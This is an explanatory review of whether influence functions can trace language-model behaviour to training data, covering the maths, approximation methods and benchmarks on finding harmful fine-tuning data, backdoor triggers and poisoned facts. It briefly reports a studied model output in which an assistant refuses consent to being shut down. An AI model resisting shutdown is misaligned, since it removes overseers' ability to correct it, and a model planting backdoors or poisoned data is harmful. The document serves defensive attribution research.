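# Do influence functions work on large language models? The evidence for and against

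## What influence functions estimate and how they are computed for language models

Influence functions estimate how much one training example changed a trained model's behavior, without retraining the model. They are a method of training data attribution, the field that scores training examples by how much each contributed to a given model output. The statistician Frank Hampel proposed them in 1974, and most of the early work applied them to small problems, such as one from 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks. Researchers later applied them to language models, and disagree about whether they still work on models that large.

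A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on 5,000 instructions with answers, and the new model explains how to commit fraud where the old one refused. The developer needs to know which examples caused the change, and there may be very few of them. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) undid a chat model's safety training with as few as 20 harmful examples, then found that influence functions were poor at identifying such examples once harmless data outnumbered them.

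The direct way to find the training examples responsible for the fraud advice is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing one example, training the model again, and checking whether the advice goes away. Testing 5,000 examples this way takes 5,000 training runs. At an hour per run, one machine would need about seven months.

### From reweighting to a formula

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, which together form a vector θ. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example z; for a language model it is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the text. Training aims at the lowest average loss over the N training examples:

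R(θ) = (1/N) · Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Call the minimum θ₀. Deleting an example outright is a jump, and calculus deals better with small steps, so the derivation gives one example z a little extra weight ε instead. Training now minimises R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ), and the minimum moves from θ₀ to a nearby point θ₀ + Δ. At a smooth minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes, is zero:

∇R(θ₀ + Δ) + ε·∇L(z, θ₀ + Δ) = 0

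For small Δ the first term is close to ∇R(θ₀) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. The piece ∇R(θ₀) vanishes because θ₀ was a minimum. In the second term the shift Δ makes a difference only of order ε², so it can go. Writing g for the gradient of the loss on z at θ₀, what remains is HΔ + εg = 0, or

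Δ = −ε · H⁻¹g

That is the movement of the parameters. The developer cares about an output, so the last step takes the gradient t of the loss on a test example, here the fraud answer itself, and multiplies. The test loss changes by about tᵀΔ, which per unit of ε comes to

influence of z on the test example = −tᵀH⁻¹g

A negative value means that increasing the weight on z makes the test output more likely. Deleting z means setting ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in test loss is tᵀH⁻¹g/N.

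Without H⁻¹, the formula would only measure whether two gradients point the same way. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. Where the loss curves sharply, moving the parameters greatly increases the loss on the other examples, so they resist the change. They offer little resistance along a flat direction, so an example with a small gradient there can shift the model further than an example with a large gradient along a sharply curved one.

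The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, so that ∇R(θ₀) = 0. It also assumes that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. Otherwise, H⁻¹ may not exist, and there may be no single minimum to follow as it moves.

Language models break both conditions. Networks with more parameters than the data can determine have many equally good minima, with flat directions between them. Developers also stop training before it converges, to save money and avoid overfitting, and away from a minimum some curvatures can be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the unmodified formula is undefined for such networks. The derivation needs a loss that is convex in the parameters. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is convex in the network's outputs but not in a deep network's parameters, so Li and colleagues are mistaken when they suggest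 that the formula applies directly because cross-entropy is strongly convex. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argued that in an unconverged network the repaired formula measures something other than the effect of retraining.

### Damping, and why it can change the ranking

Researchers commonly replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which is derived by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near θ₀ and so never has negative curvature. G can still have zero curvature in some directions, so they also add a small constant λ to every entry on its diagonal, a step called damping. This raises the curvature in every direction by λ, so none is zero and the matrix can be inverted. Bae and colleagues point out that damping is equivalent to a penalty on moving the parameters away from their current values.

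Researchers have to choose the damping term λ. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters and set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adopted the same rule, and Li and colleagues also follow Grosse's group on damping.

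The crudest option is to leave out the Hessian and score each training example by the dot product tᵀg. This is gradient similarity, which Li and colleagues call "Hessian-free". It takes almost no computation beyond the gradients.

A model with two parameters shows how much these choices can affect influence scores. Suppose the loss has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, and the test gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (1, 0), which lies along the high-curvature direction. Example B has a smaller gradient, (0, 0.2), along the low-curvature direction. Ignoring the sign, the scores are as follows.

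| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 1 | 0.2 | A |
| Exact inverse, no damping | 0.1 | 2 | B |
| Damping λ = 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.33 | B |
| Damping λ = 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0020 | A |

The exact inverse divides A's score by 10 and B's by 0.1, which reverses their order and puts B ahead. Setting λ to a tenth of the average curvature, about 0.5 here, keeps B ahead, but A leads again once λ passes roughly 2.4. At λ = 100, the damped curvatures are 110 and 100.1. Dividing by such similar numbers hardly distinguishes the directions, so the result is close to gradient similarity divided by 100, and computing the Hessian adds little.

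### Approximating the inverse

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so nobody forms the full Hessian. The formula requires only the product H⁻¹t, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product (iHVP). Once a researcher has the iHVP for a test example, computing the influence of each training example takes one gradient and one dot product. The methods in use differ mainly in how they approximate the iHVP.

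LiSSA approximates the damped iHVP iteratively. It starts from r = t and repeatedly replaces r with t + (I − α(G + λI))r, where α is a scaling factor small enough to prevent divergence. After enough steps, αr approaches the damped iHVP. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and Grosse and colleagues report that accurate results often take thousands of steps. Kwon and colleagues and Li and colleagues both ran ten. Convergence is slowest in the flat directions, where the Hessian matters most. In the two-parameter example, without damping and with α = 0.1, ten steps bring the multiplier for the flat direction to about 1.05 when it should be 10, so B scores 0.21 instead of 2.

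The matrix G + λI is an average over training examples, and DataInf approximates its inverse by inverting each example's contribution and averaging the results. Each contribution is a gradient times its own transpose, plus a multiple of the identity, so an exact formula gives its inverse without iteration. The averaged result is still approximate, and Kwon and colleagues could only bound its error by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They compared the methods with exact damped influence on RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for the exact computation. In one setting, on a paraphrase-detection dataset, DataInf correlated with the exact values at 0.64, gradient similarity at 0.50 and LiSSA at 0.45. On another dataset, computing 4,500 influence values took DataInf 13 seconds, LiSSA 70 seconds and the exact method over three hours.

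EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) works layer by layer and ignores curvature between layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and then re-estimates the curvature along each direction these matrices define. It is fitted once per model, and each iHVP then takes a few matrix multiplications. Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster when they had many outputs to explain.

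Even when the iHVP takes little compute, the gradients of the training examples must still be computed. For a whole pretraining corpus, this takes as much compute as pretraining did. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to avoid this problem, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of trained parameters. LoRA freezes the original model and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose product it adds to chosen weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a LoRA update of rank 4, the rank that Li and colleagues used, trains 32,768 parameters instead of about 16.8 million. Gradients and curvature are then needed only for the trained parameters, and DataInf's error bound falls as their number falls. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, DataInf's agreement with exact influence generally declined as the rank rose from 1 to 4, as the bound would suggest.

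EK-FAC depends closely on the network's architecture, and Kwon and colleagues judged that it does not carry over easily to LoRA. Li and colleagues, working with LoRA, tested DataInf, LiSSA and gradient similarity but not EK-FAC, so their results do not directly show how well EK-FAC works.

### Rivals that use no parameter gradients

RepSim ranks training examples by how similar their hidden states are to the test example's. Hidden states are the vectors that the network computes as it processes text. Li and colleagues use the final layer's hidden state at the last token because it contains the information the model uses to predict the next word. RepSim needs only one pass through the model per example and doesn't require approximating or damping a Hessian.

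BM25 is a standard text-search score that adds up the words two texts share and gives rare words more weight. It does not use the model. Researchers use it as a baseline and sometimes as a filter. Grosse and colleagues used a variant to cut a pretraining corpus to 10,000 candidates per test output before computing any gradients. They warned that such a filter hides cases where a model generalises between texts with few words in common.

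RepSim and BM25 measure resemblance. Neither contains any estimate of what would happen if an example were missing from the training set.

### Two meanings of "works"

Whether that omission counts against them depends on what an attribution method is for, and researchers have used two standards.

By the standard of prediction, an influence function works if it correctly predicts what retraining would do. Koh and Liang tested this by deleting examples and retraining. The predictions closely matched the results for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86 with damping of 0.01. Bae and colleagues recount that later studies of neural networks often found a poor match. Deleting single examples is also an awkward test for large models, and a common substitute is to retrain on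 random subsets of the data and check whether the influence scores predict the resulting outputs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists this measure as the linear datamodeling score.

By the retrieval standard, a method works if it ranks highly the examples that the experimenter already believes to be responsible, such as mislabelled items, poisoned items or sentences that state a fact. These tests require no retraining, which partly explains their popularity. Bae and colleagues add that researchers turned to them because influence estimates matched retraining so poorly. Kwon and colleagues assumed that training examples of the same class as the test example should be the most influential, and acknowledged that this was a proxy.

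The standards for judging influence scores can disagree. Suppose twenty near-identical examples all teach a model to help with fraud. Deleting one would change little because nineteen remain, so a perfect forecast of leave-one-out retraining could give each a modest score, while a retrieval test would count all twenty as correct answers. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this failure to capture group effects among the known weaknesses of the leave-one-out target. An example can also have a large influence without being one that a retrieval test is looking for. When Kwon and colleagues searched for mislabelled data, DataInf sometimes did better than the exact influence values it approximates. They suggested that correctly labelled but ambiguous examples can also have a large influence. A high score for such an example would be accurate as a forecast but would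 count as an error in a search for mislabelled data.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) distinguishes "influence", for examples that affect a prediction, from "attribution", for examples that entail the fact, and reports that BM25 still performed best on attribution. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to combine the two. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the examples that carry a chosen property. After checking that only the first model had learned the property, they tested whether influence functions could find the removed examples.

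## The case that influence functions fail: tests against representation similarity

Most of the evidence against influence functions on language models comes from retrieval tests. The best known are those of Li and colleagues, who posted their study in September 2024 and revised it that December. The figures here come from the December revision. The version published in November 2025, in the Findings of the language-processing conference EMNLP, has the same abstract and conclusions.

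Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, and compared three influence methods (DataInf, LiSSA and gradient similarity) with RepSim. In every task the training data fell into groups, and a correct method should rank examples from the test example's own group highest. Accuracy is the share of test examples whose top-ranked training example comes from their own group. Coverage is the share of the top c training examples that come from the test example's group, where c is the size of that group. A random ranking would score the group's share of the training data on both measures.

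### Harmful data, classes and backdoors

For the harmful-data task, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless instructions. (They describe the two larger mixtures as having 120 and 240 harmless instructions, but their results table lists 60 and 230.) Fine-tuning Llama2 on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples raised its rate of harmful answers to held-out requests from 0.24% to 90.48%. Harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%.

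The class task used three datasets of 1,000 examples. Emotion has sentences that each express one of five emotions, Grammars has ten kinds of sentence transformation, such as reversing the word order, and MathQA has ten kinds of arithmetic word problem. For the backdoor task, Li and colleagues added trigger phrases to the end of harmful requests and trained the models to comply when a trigger was present and refuse otherwise. The datasets contained one, three or five triggers, with groups of equal size.

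The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the two models and, for the influence columns, across the three influence methods. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Chance | Influence accuracy | RepSim accuracy | Influence coverage | RepSim coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, 20 of 40 | 50 | 82.5–95.0 | 97.5–100 | 42.5–65.5 | 97.9–98.4 |
| Harmful, 20 of 80 | 25 | 7.5–52.5 | 97.5–98.3 | 24.0–33.8 | 47.9–49.7 |
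| Harmful, 20 of 250 | 8 | 0.1–21.2 | 96.0–97.7 | 10.1–14.3 | 16.1–51.3 |
| Emotion | 20 | 26.7–43.8 | 88.5–92.2 | 23.3–27.5 | 48.0–72.9 |
| Grammars | 10 | 14.0–54.1 | 100 | 12.6–28.2 | 98.3–98.8 |
| MathQA | 10 | 94.0–99.0 | 100 | 68.0–85.2 | 100 |
| Backdoor, 1 trigger | 50 | 72.0–82.0 | 100 | 73.0–78.9 | 98.3–99.9 |
| Backdoor, 3 triggers | 25 | 31.0–52.0 | 100 | 21.4–35.4 | 94.6–99.1 |
| Backdoor, 5 triggers | 17 | 16.3–42.6 | 95.7–100 | 18.4–26.9 | 88.9–91.3 |

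RepSim had the higher accuracy in every row, usually by a wide margin. In one case from Li and colleagues, the test prompt asked for help with a financial crime. The top-ranked example was about recycling paper for DataInf, an explanation of linear regression for both LiSSA and gradient similarity, and a request about another financial crime for RepSim.

The influence methods came close to representation similarity only on MathQA. Each MathQA category is a single template with different numbers filled in, so problems in the same category share most of their words. BM25, a text-search method, could probably sort them too, but Li and colleagues did not include it as a baseline.

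### Scores below chance

When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, gradient similarity on Llama2 had an accuracy of 0.1% and LiSSA 0.3%. A random ranking would put a harmful example first about 8% of the time. Scores this far below chance mean that something was pushing harmless examples to the top whatever the test prompt. A few harmless examples with very large gradients would be enough to cause this, because a dot product grows with the length of either vector. Further down the list, gradient similarity did somewhat better than chance, with a coverage of 13.4%.

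Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in the iHVP, uncertain convergence and the definition of influence. The below-chance scores suggest a simpler contributing cause, which their later work on gradient length helps identify.

RepSim's coverage is weaker than its accuracy. In the same mixture of 250, about ten of its top 20 examples were harmful on Llama2 and about three on Mistral, where the influence methods found about two. Deleting Mistral's top 20 for a single bad output would therefore leave most of the harmful data in place with either approach, although combining the rankings for many bad outputs might find more.

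### What counts as a correct answer

There is good evidence that the 20 harmful examples together caused the harmful outputs, since fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the model's safety almost intact. A developer who wants to find those examples has good reason to prefer RepSim. But Li and colleagues did not remove individual examples and retrain, so we don't know whether the harmful example that RepSim ranked first mattered more than the other 19.

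The expected groups are harder to trust on Emotion and Grammars, where a training sentence labelled "fearful" may teach the model how to format its answer to a sad sentence. Labels based on resemblance also give an advantage to methods that measure it, such as representation similarity.

The backdoor task has a similar problem when there are several triggers. In the sample data, the same harmful request appears with each trigger, and the answers differ mainly in their opening words. An example with a similar request and a different trigger may well make the harmful answer more likely, yet selecting it counts as a mistake. This may explain part of the fall in the influence methods' accuracy from 72–82% with one trigger to 16–43% with five. Chance accuracy also fell, from 50% to 17%.

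Li and colleagues ran one test that involved retraining. They took the training examples that a method ranked highest for each validation example in the class datasets, pooled them into a smaller dataset and fine-tuned a model on it. On Emotion and Grammars, the models trained on RepSim's selections were more accurate. On MathQA, all four methods' selections did about as well as the full training set.

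This shows which examples are enough to teach a task, not which ones produced a particular output. RepSim tends to find examples of the same class as each validation example, so its pooled dataset is likely to cover every class. A method that ranks the same few examples highest for every validation example would produce a narrower dataset and probably a worse model.

### RepT and the length of gradients

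*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used larger datasets, compared six gradient-based methods and proposed a replacement, RepT. For each example, RepT joins two vectors from one layer. One is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which describes how to change that hidden state to make the response more likely. RepT then ranks training examples by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. RepT therefore still uses gradients, but takes them with respect to hidden states instead of parameters.

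The harmful-data and backdoor tests each had 250 poisoned examples among 5,000. In the backdoor test, a trigger token at the start of an instruction changed the sentiment of the response. A third test had 100 false statements among 1,000 examples, some made by changes such as replacing the chemical symbol for silver with the one for sodium. The table shows precision in the top 10 on Llama2-7B, which is the share of the ten highest-ranked examples that were poisoned. TracIn is a form of gradient similarity. LESS adjusts gradients with statistics from the training optimiser, then compares them by cosine similarity.

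| Method | Harmful data (chance 0.05) | Backdoor (chance 0.05) | False symbol for silver (chance 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.759 |
| DataInf | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.678 |
| TracIn | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.722 |
| TracIn, normalised | 0.635 | 0.124 | 0.688 |
| LESS | 0.904 | 0.121 | 0.363 |
| RepT | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

On backdoors, the parameter-gradient methods did little better than chance. Their best score across the three models tested was 0.242, for LESS on Qwen2.5-7B, while RepT scored 1.000 on all three.

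Gradient length strongly affects the results in the harmful-data column. An example's gradient is an average over its response tokens, and Li and colleagues found that shorter responses have longer gradients. With a plain dot product, a short harmless answer can therefore outrank a long harmful one. Normalising the gradients raised TracIn's precision from 0.035 to 0.635, though Li and colleagues call the improvement slight. The bias toward short responses probably also contributed to the below-chance scores in their 2024 study.

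Normalising also departs from the influence formula. Other things being equal, an example with a larger gradient moves the parameters further, so ignoring gradient length discards part of the effect the method is meant to estimate. On the silver test, normalising lowered TracIn's precision on all three models, for example from 0.856 to 0.584 on Llama3-8B. The false statements that Li and colleagues show are single sentences, so the bias towards short responses may have helped the influence methods on this test.

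Even so, a precision of 0.759 is evidence that influence functions pick up something in models of this size. Their precision was lower further down the list, at 0.347 in the top 100, compared with 0.939 for RepT.

RepT also needs far less compute. On Llama2-7B with LoRA, the influence function took about 20 hours and RepT took 22 minutes. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the influence function ran out of memory. Some of the baseline figures are uncertain. LESS's top-100 precision on harmful data is 0.425 in the main results but 0.851 in the efficiency comparison for the same model, though RepT scores higher than both.

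### An independent benchmark

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested a similar set of methods, plus EK-FAC. For their filtering task, they hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They then added 66 to 121 safe refusals, in which a model declines a harmful request, and repeated the test.

Jiao and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve. A score of 1 means every unsafe example ranks above all the others, while a random ranking would score below 0.01. The table gives averages over three unsafe datasets. They could not run DataInf or EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter model.

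| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | With refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Gradient similarity, cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | – | – |

RepSim performed best on both Llama models, but LESS was slightly ahead on Pythia-1b. EK-FAC did only a little better than plain gradient similarity on Llama-3.2-1B, so Li's comparison would probably have had the same outcome if it had included EK-FAC. All the methods performed far above chance.

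Adding the refusals hurt every attribution method, and RepSim on the 8B model fell the furthest. Wildguard, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, hardly changed, going from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution rankings evidently depended heavily on what the user had asked and too little on whether the answer was safe. Li's harmful-data test did not have this difficulty because its harmless examples came from general instructions. Li's backdoor data did include refusals, and RepSim separated them almost perfectly, but a trigger phrase also marked the difference in that data.

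The results also depend on which outputs are tested. Jiao and colleagues used reference answers from the datasets. When they substituted unsafe responses generated by Pythia-1b, the gradient-based methods' scores on one dataset fell from about 1 to below 0.01. Developers investigating a bad output usually start with a response the model generated.

### When labels and retraining disagree

Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe, retrained the model and measured how often it gave harmful answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, without added refusals, RepSim found the labelled examples almost perfectly, and LESS did much worse. Yet the model was safer after removing LESS's selections, with harmful-answer rates of 22.7%, 72.0% and 55.3% on the three datasets, compared with 29.3%, 80.0% and 74.0% for RepSim. Removing LESS's selections led to a lower rate than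 removing RepSim's in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

These measurements are noisy. For example, the 22.7% is lower than the 32.0% for a model trained on none of the unsafe examples. But nine results in the same direction are hard to explain by noise alone, and they suggest that the best method for finding labelled data isn't necessarily the best for finding the data that changed the model.

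The fact-tracing task supports this. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in training statements, such as Microsoft with Google, so that a model would learn consistent falsehoods and shared words would be less useful for tracing them to their source. On the 8B model, RepSim found 62.5% of the responsible statements in its top 50, and cosine gradient similarity found 62.6%. The researchers then removed each method's top ten examples per name and retrained. The model still gave the false answer 20.2% of the time without RepSim's examples, but only 1.0% of the time without those chosen by cosine gradient similarity.

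The pattern does not hold for every influence method. Plain gradient similarity left the false answer in place 32.5% of the time on the 8B model. DataInf and EK-FAC did better than RepSim in this test on Llama-3.2-1B but worse on Pythia-1b. Jiao and colleagues write that attribution methods consistently outperform RepSim and BM25 at retrieving the planted facts, but in their results on Llama-3.2-1B, RepSim found more of them than DataInf, EK-FAC or plain gradient similarity.

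Finding labelled evidence and retraining gave the most different results on an older fact-tracing dataset, in which the supporting examples share wording with the questions. On the 8B model, BM25 found 86.6% of the labelled evidence in its top 50 and LESS found 3.6%. The model answered 39.3% of the questions correctly when retrained without BM25's top ten examples and 29.3% when retrained without LESS's. The model therefore relied more on LESS's top examples, even though LESS found hardly any of the examples that state the facts.

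Neither approach helped much with choosing training data, the task in Li's subset test. Jiao and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from 200,000 to prepare a Llama model for a general-knowledge exam. The model scored 61.2 with RepSim's selection, 58.4 with cosine gradient similarity's, and an average of 60.2 with random selections.

### How far the rankings agree

If representation and gradient methods ranked training data in much the same way, RepSim could replace influence functions with less compute. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* by comparing 12 methods, including Li's version of RepSim, on seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on five datasets and scored 1,000 random training documents for each combination of model and dataset.

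Rank correlations between gradient methods and hidden-state methods were low. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Between types, it exceeded 65% only when they paired word-overlap methods with separate text-embedding models, so RepSim's scores do little to predict how a gradient method would rank documents.

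Some of the disagreement may be noise, because most of 1,000 random documents probably have little effect on any one output. However, agreement between types was also weak on a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list.

Schoenegger and Roth examined 60 cases by hand and found that gradient methods and RepSim sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements about when a model's knowledge ends, though the two share no topic. They did not test which rankings were right, but two rankings that barely correlate cannot both closely predict what retraining would do.

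## The case that influence estimates carry real information: controlled data and retraining

Two kinds of experiment depend less on guesses about which examples mattered than retrieval tests do. One uses training data shown to have taught the model something, and the other changes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. Jiao and colleagues' retraining results already favoured some gradient methods over RepSim, and several groups ran more such experiments in 2026.

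The earliest results on large models were mostly qualitative. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to search the pretraining data of four models (810 million to 52 billion parameters) for the sequences that most influenced particular outputs. One output was an assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

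Such a change with model size is hard to explain if the scores are noise. But deciding what is relevant takes judgement, and Grosse and colleagues usually left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant.

Retraining would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against a substitute that Bae and colleagues proposed. The substitute re-optimises the model with extra weight on one example, while penalising large changes in the parameters or in the outputs on the training data. On the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC and LiSSA matched its results more closely than gradient similarity did. Grosse and colleagues left open how well the substitute reflects real training.

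### Removing a pattern, then looking for it

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues reported on small GPT-2-type models they trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they used a parser to find the sentences containing the pattern and trained a second model without those sentences.

One pattern was reflexive pronouns. A model that has learned it gives a higher probability to "The boy hurt himself" than to "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the sentence pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which is good evidence that the full model learned the difference from the sentences missing from the filtered data. They then scored each of five million training sentences by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels whatever the two sentences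 share.

On the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, influence functions did best with sentences like "There are few cars", where only some quantifiers are grammatical. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. That share was at most 51% for question word order and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and at most 30% for reflexives. K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without the final re-estimation of curvature, did best on all four patterns. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest method, which suggests that including the Hessian helps.

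Some of the misses may be relevant, because K-FAC often gave high scores to sentences with part of the pattern, such as a negation without the word that needs it. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" links a pronoun to the subject, as a sentence with a reflexive does. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without these partial matches, so nobody knows how much they helped.

BM25 found reflexives perfectly, probably because the query contains the word that defines the pattern. It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on the other patterns. For reflexives and negation words, the influence methods worked well only when given the incorrect sentence as well as the correct one. A developer investigating a bad output rarely has such a closely matched pair.

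Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues used facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and counted a training sentence as correct only if it named both. Precision in the top ten was at most 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Both figures are still far above chance. If 100 sentences out of five million support a fact, a random pick would be right about once in 50,000 tries.

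On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences named only one of the two entities. The filter had also removed many such sentences, so some of these misses were part of the data whose removal erased the fact. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were another problem, making up 22% of the top sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute them to normalising the gradients, a step that reduced a bias towards short responses in Li and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

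The results for facts come from a small sample (52 facts from the general corpus and 261 from Wikipedia) because the filtered models still knew more than half of the facts the full models had learned. Sindlinger and colleagues also used a single random seed, and influence estimates vary between training runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. They did not test RepSim.

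### Invented facts and vanishing gradients

CATT, a benchmark from October 2026, uses facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Steven Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on documents about invented functions. Each function always returns the same value, and its name and value are both new tokens. For a query about a function's output, an attribution method should rank the documents about that function first. A second task used invented rules for sorting objects into two queues.

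Recall is the share of a fact's N documents that appear in the top N. EK-FAC's recall was 0.70 with one document for each of 50 functions and 0.45 with 50 documents for each. A random ranking would score 0.02. TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections before estimating curvature, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35, and no gradient method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules.

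Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition of the same fact, but the number of training passes also changed. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when each function had one document and only four times when each had 50.

BM25 did well throughout because the query and the right documents share distinctive words. RepSim, which was strong in Li's tests, was weak in every setting. The difference in format is a likely reason. Li's training and test examples looked alike, whereas the CATT query is a single line and the documents on functions are tutorials, unit tests and reference pages of about 240 tokens. The hidden state at the end of a long document may reflect its closing words more than the function it describes.

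Yu and colleagues traced much of the gradient methods' failure to the loss function. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Cross-entropy is −log p, so its gradient with respect to the parameters is

∇L_CE = −∇p / p

An alternative loss, the negative log-odds, compares p with the combined probability of all other tokens. It equals −log(p / (1 − p)), and its gradient is

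∇L_odds = −∇p / p − ∇p / (1 − p) = −∇p / (p(1 − p))

Comparing the two gives

∇L_CE = (1 − p) · ∇L_odds

The cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the log-odds gradient, but its length is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. A token predicted with probability 0.99 therefore keeps only 1% of the length of its log-odds gradient, while one predicted with probability 0.2 keeps 80%. After fine-tuning, the model may be very confident about the tokens that state a fact it has learned, in which case those tokens contribute almost nothing to the document's score. The document's gradient is also an average over all its tokens, which dilutes the few that matter.

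The repair computes the training gradients from the negative log-odds and scores each document by only its highest-scoring tokens, for example the top ten. On one model, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Using only the top ten tokens raised this to 0.30, using log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all the CATT settings, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

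The repaired score departs from the influence formula, because the model was trained on cross-entropy, and under that loss a confidently predicted token has little effect on the parameters by the end of training. But the token may have had a large effect earlier, while the model was still learning it, and removing the document would undo that effect. This could be why log-odds scores are better at finding the documents a model depends on.

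A retraining experiment suggests that influence estimates carry real information. Yu and colleagues took FTRACE-TREX, an older fact-tracing benchmark, removed the documents that each method ranked highest, and retrained with eight random seeds. When they removed the most documents, accuracy on the facts fell by 30% with standard EK-FAC and by 46% with the repaired version. The drop rose from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity, and from 8% to 40% for TRAK with log-odds alone. Choosing only the top tokens changed the drop here by at most six points in either direction.

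### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Other retraining experiments have produced evidence against influence functions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC to estimate which fine-tuning examples most increased or decreased a model's tendency to decline questions it could not reliably answer. They took the top or bottom 2.5% of the ranked examples, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained the model. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing what the influence formula is meant to predict. Across four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effects were no more reliable than those of changing random examples, and some went in the wrong direction.

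Luo and colleagues then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers. The models declined more often when the new answers were "I can't answer that" responses and less often when they were confident. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B. The table gives scores on two safety tests, where higher is safer. The unmodified model scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench. The influence columns give the scores when they changed the examples that EK-FAC had predicted would most encourage refusal.

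| Change | WildJailbreak, influence | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, influence | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

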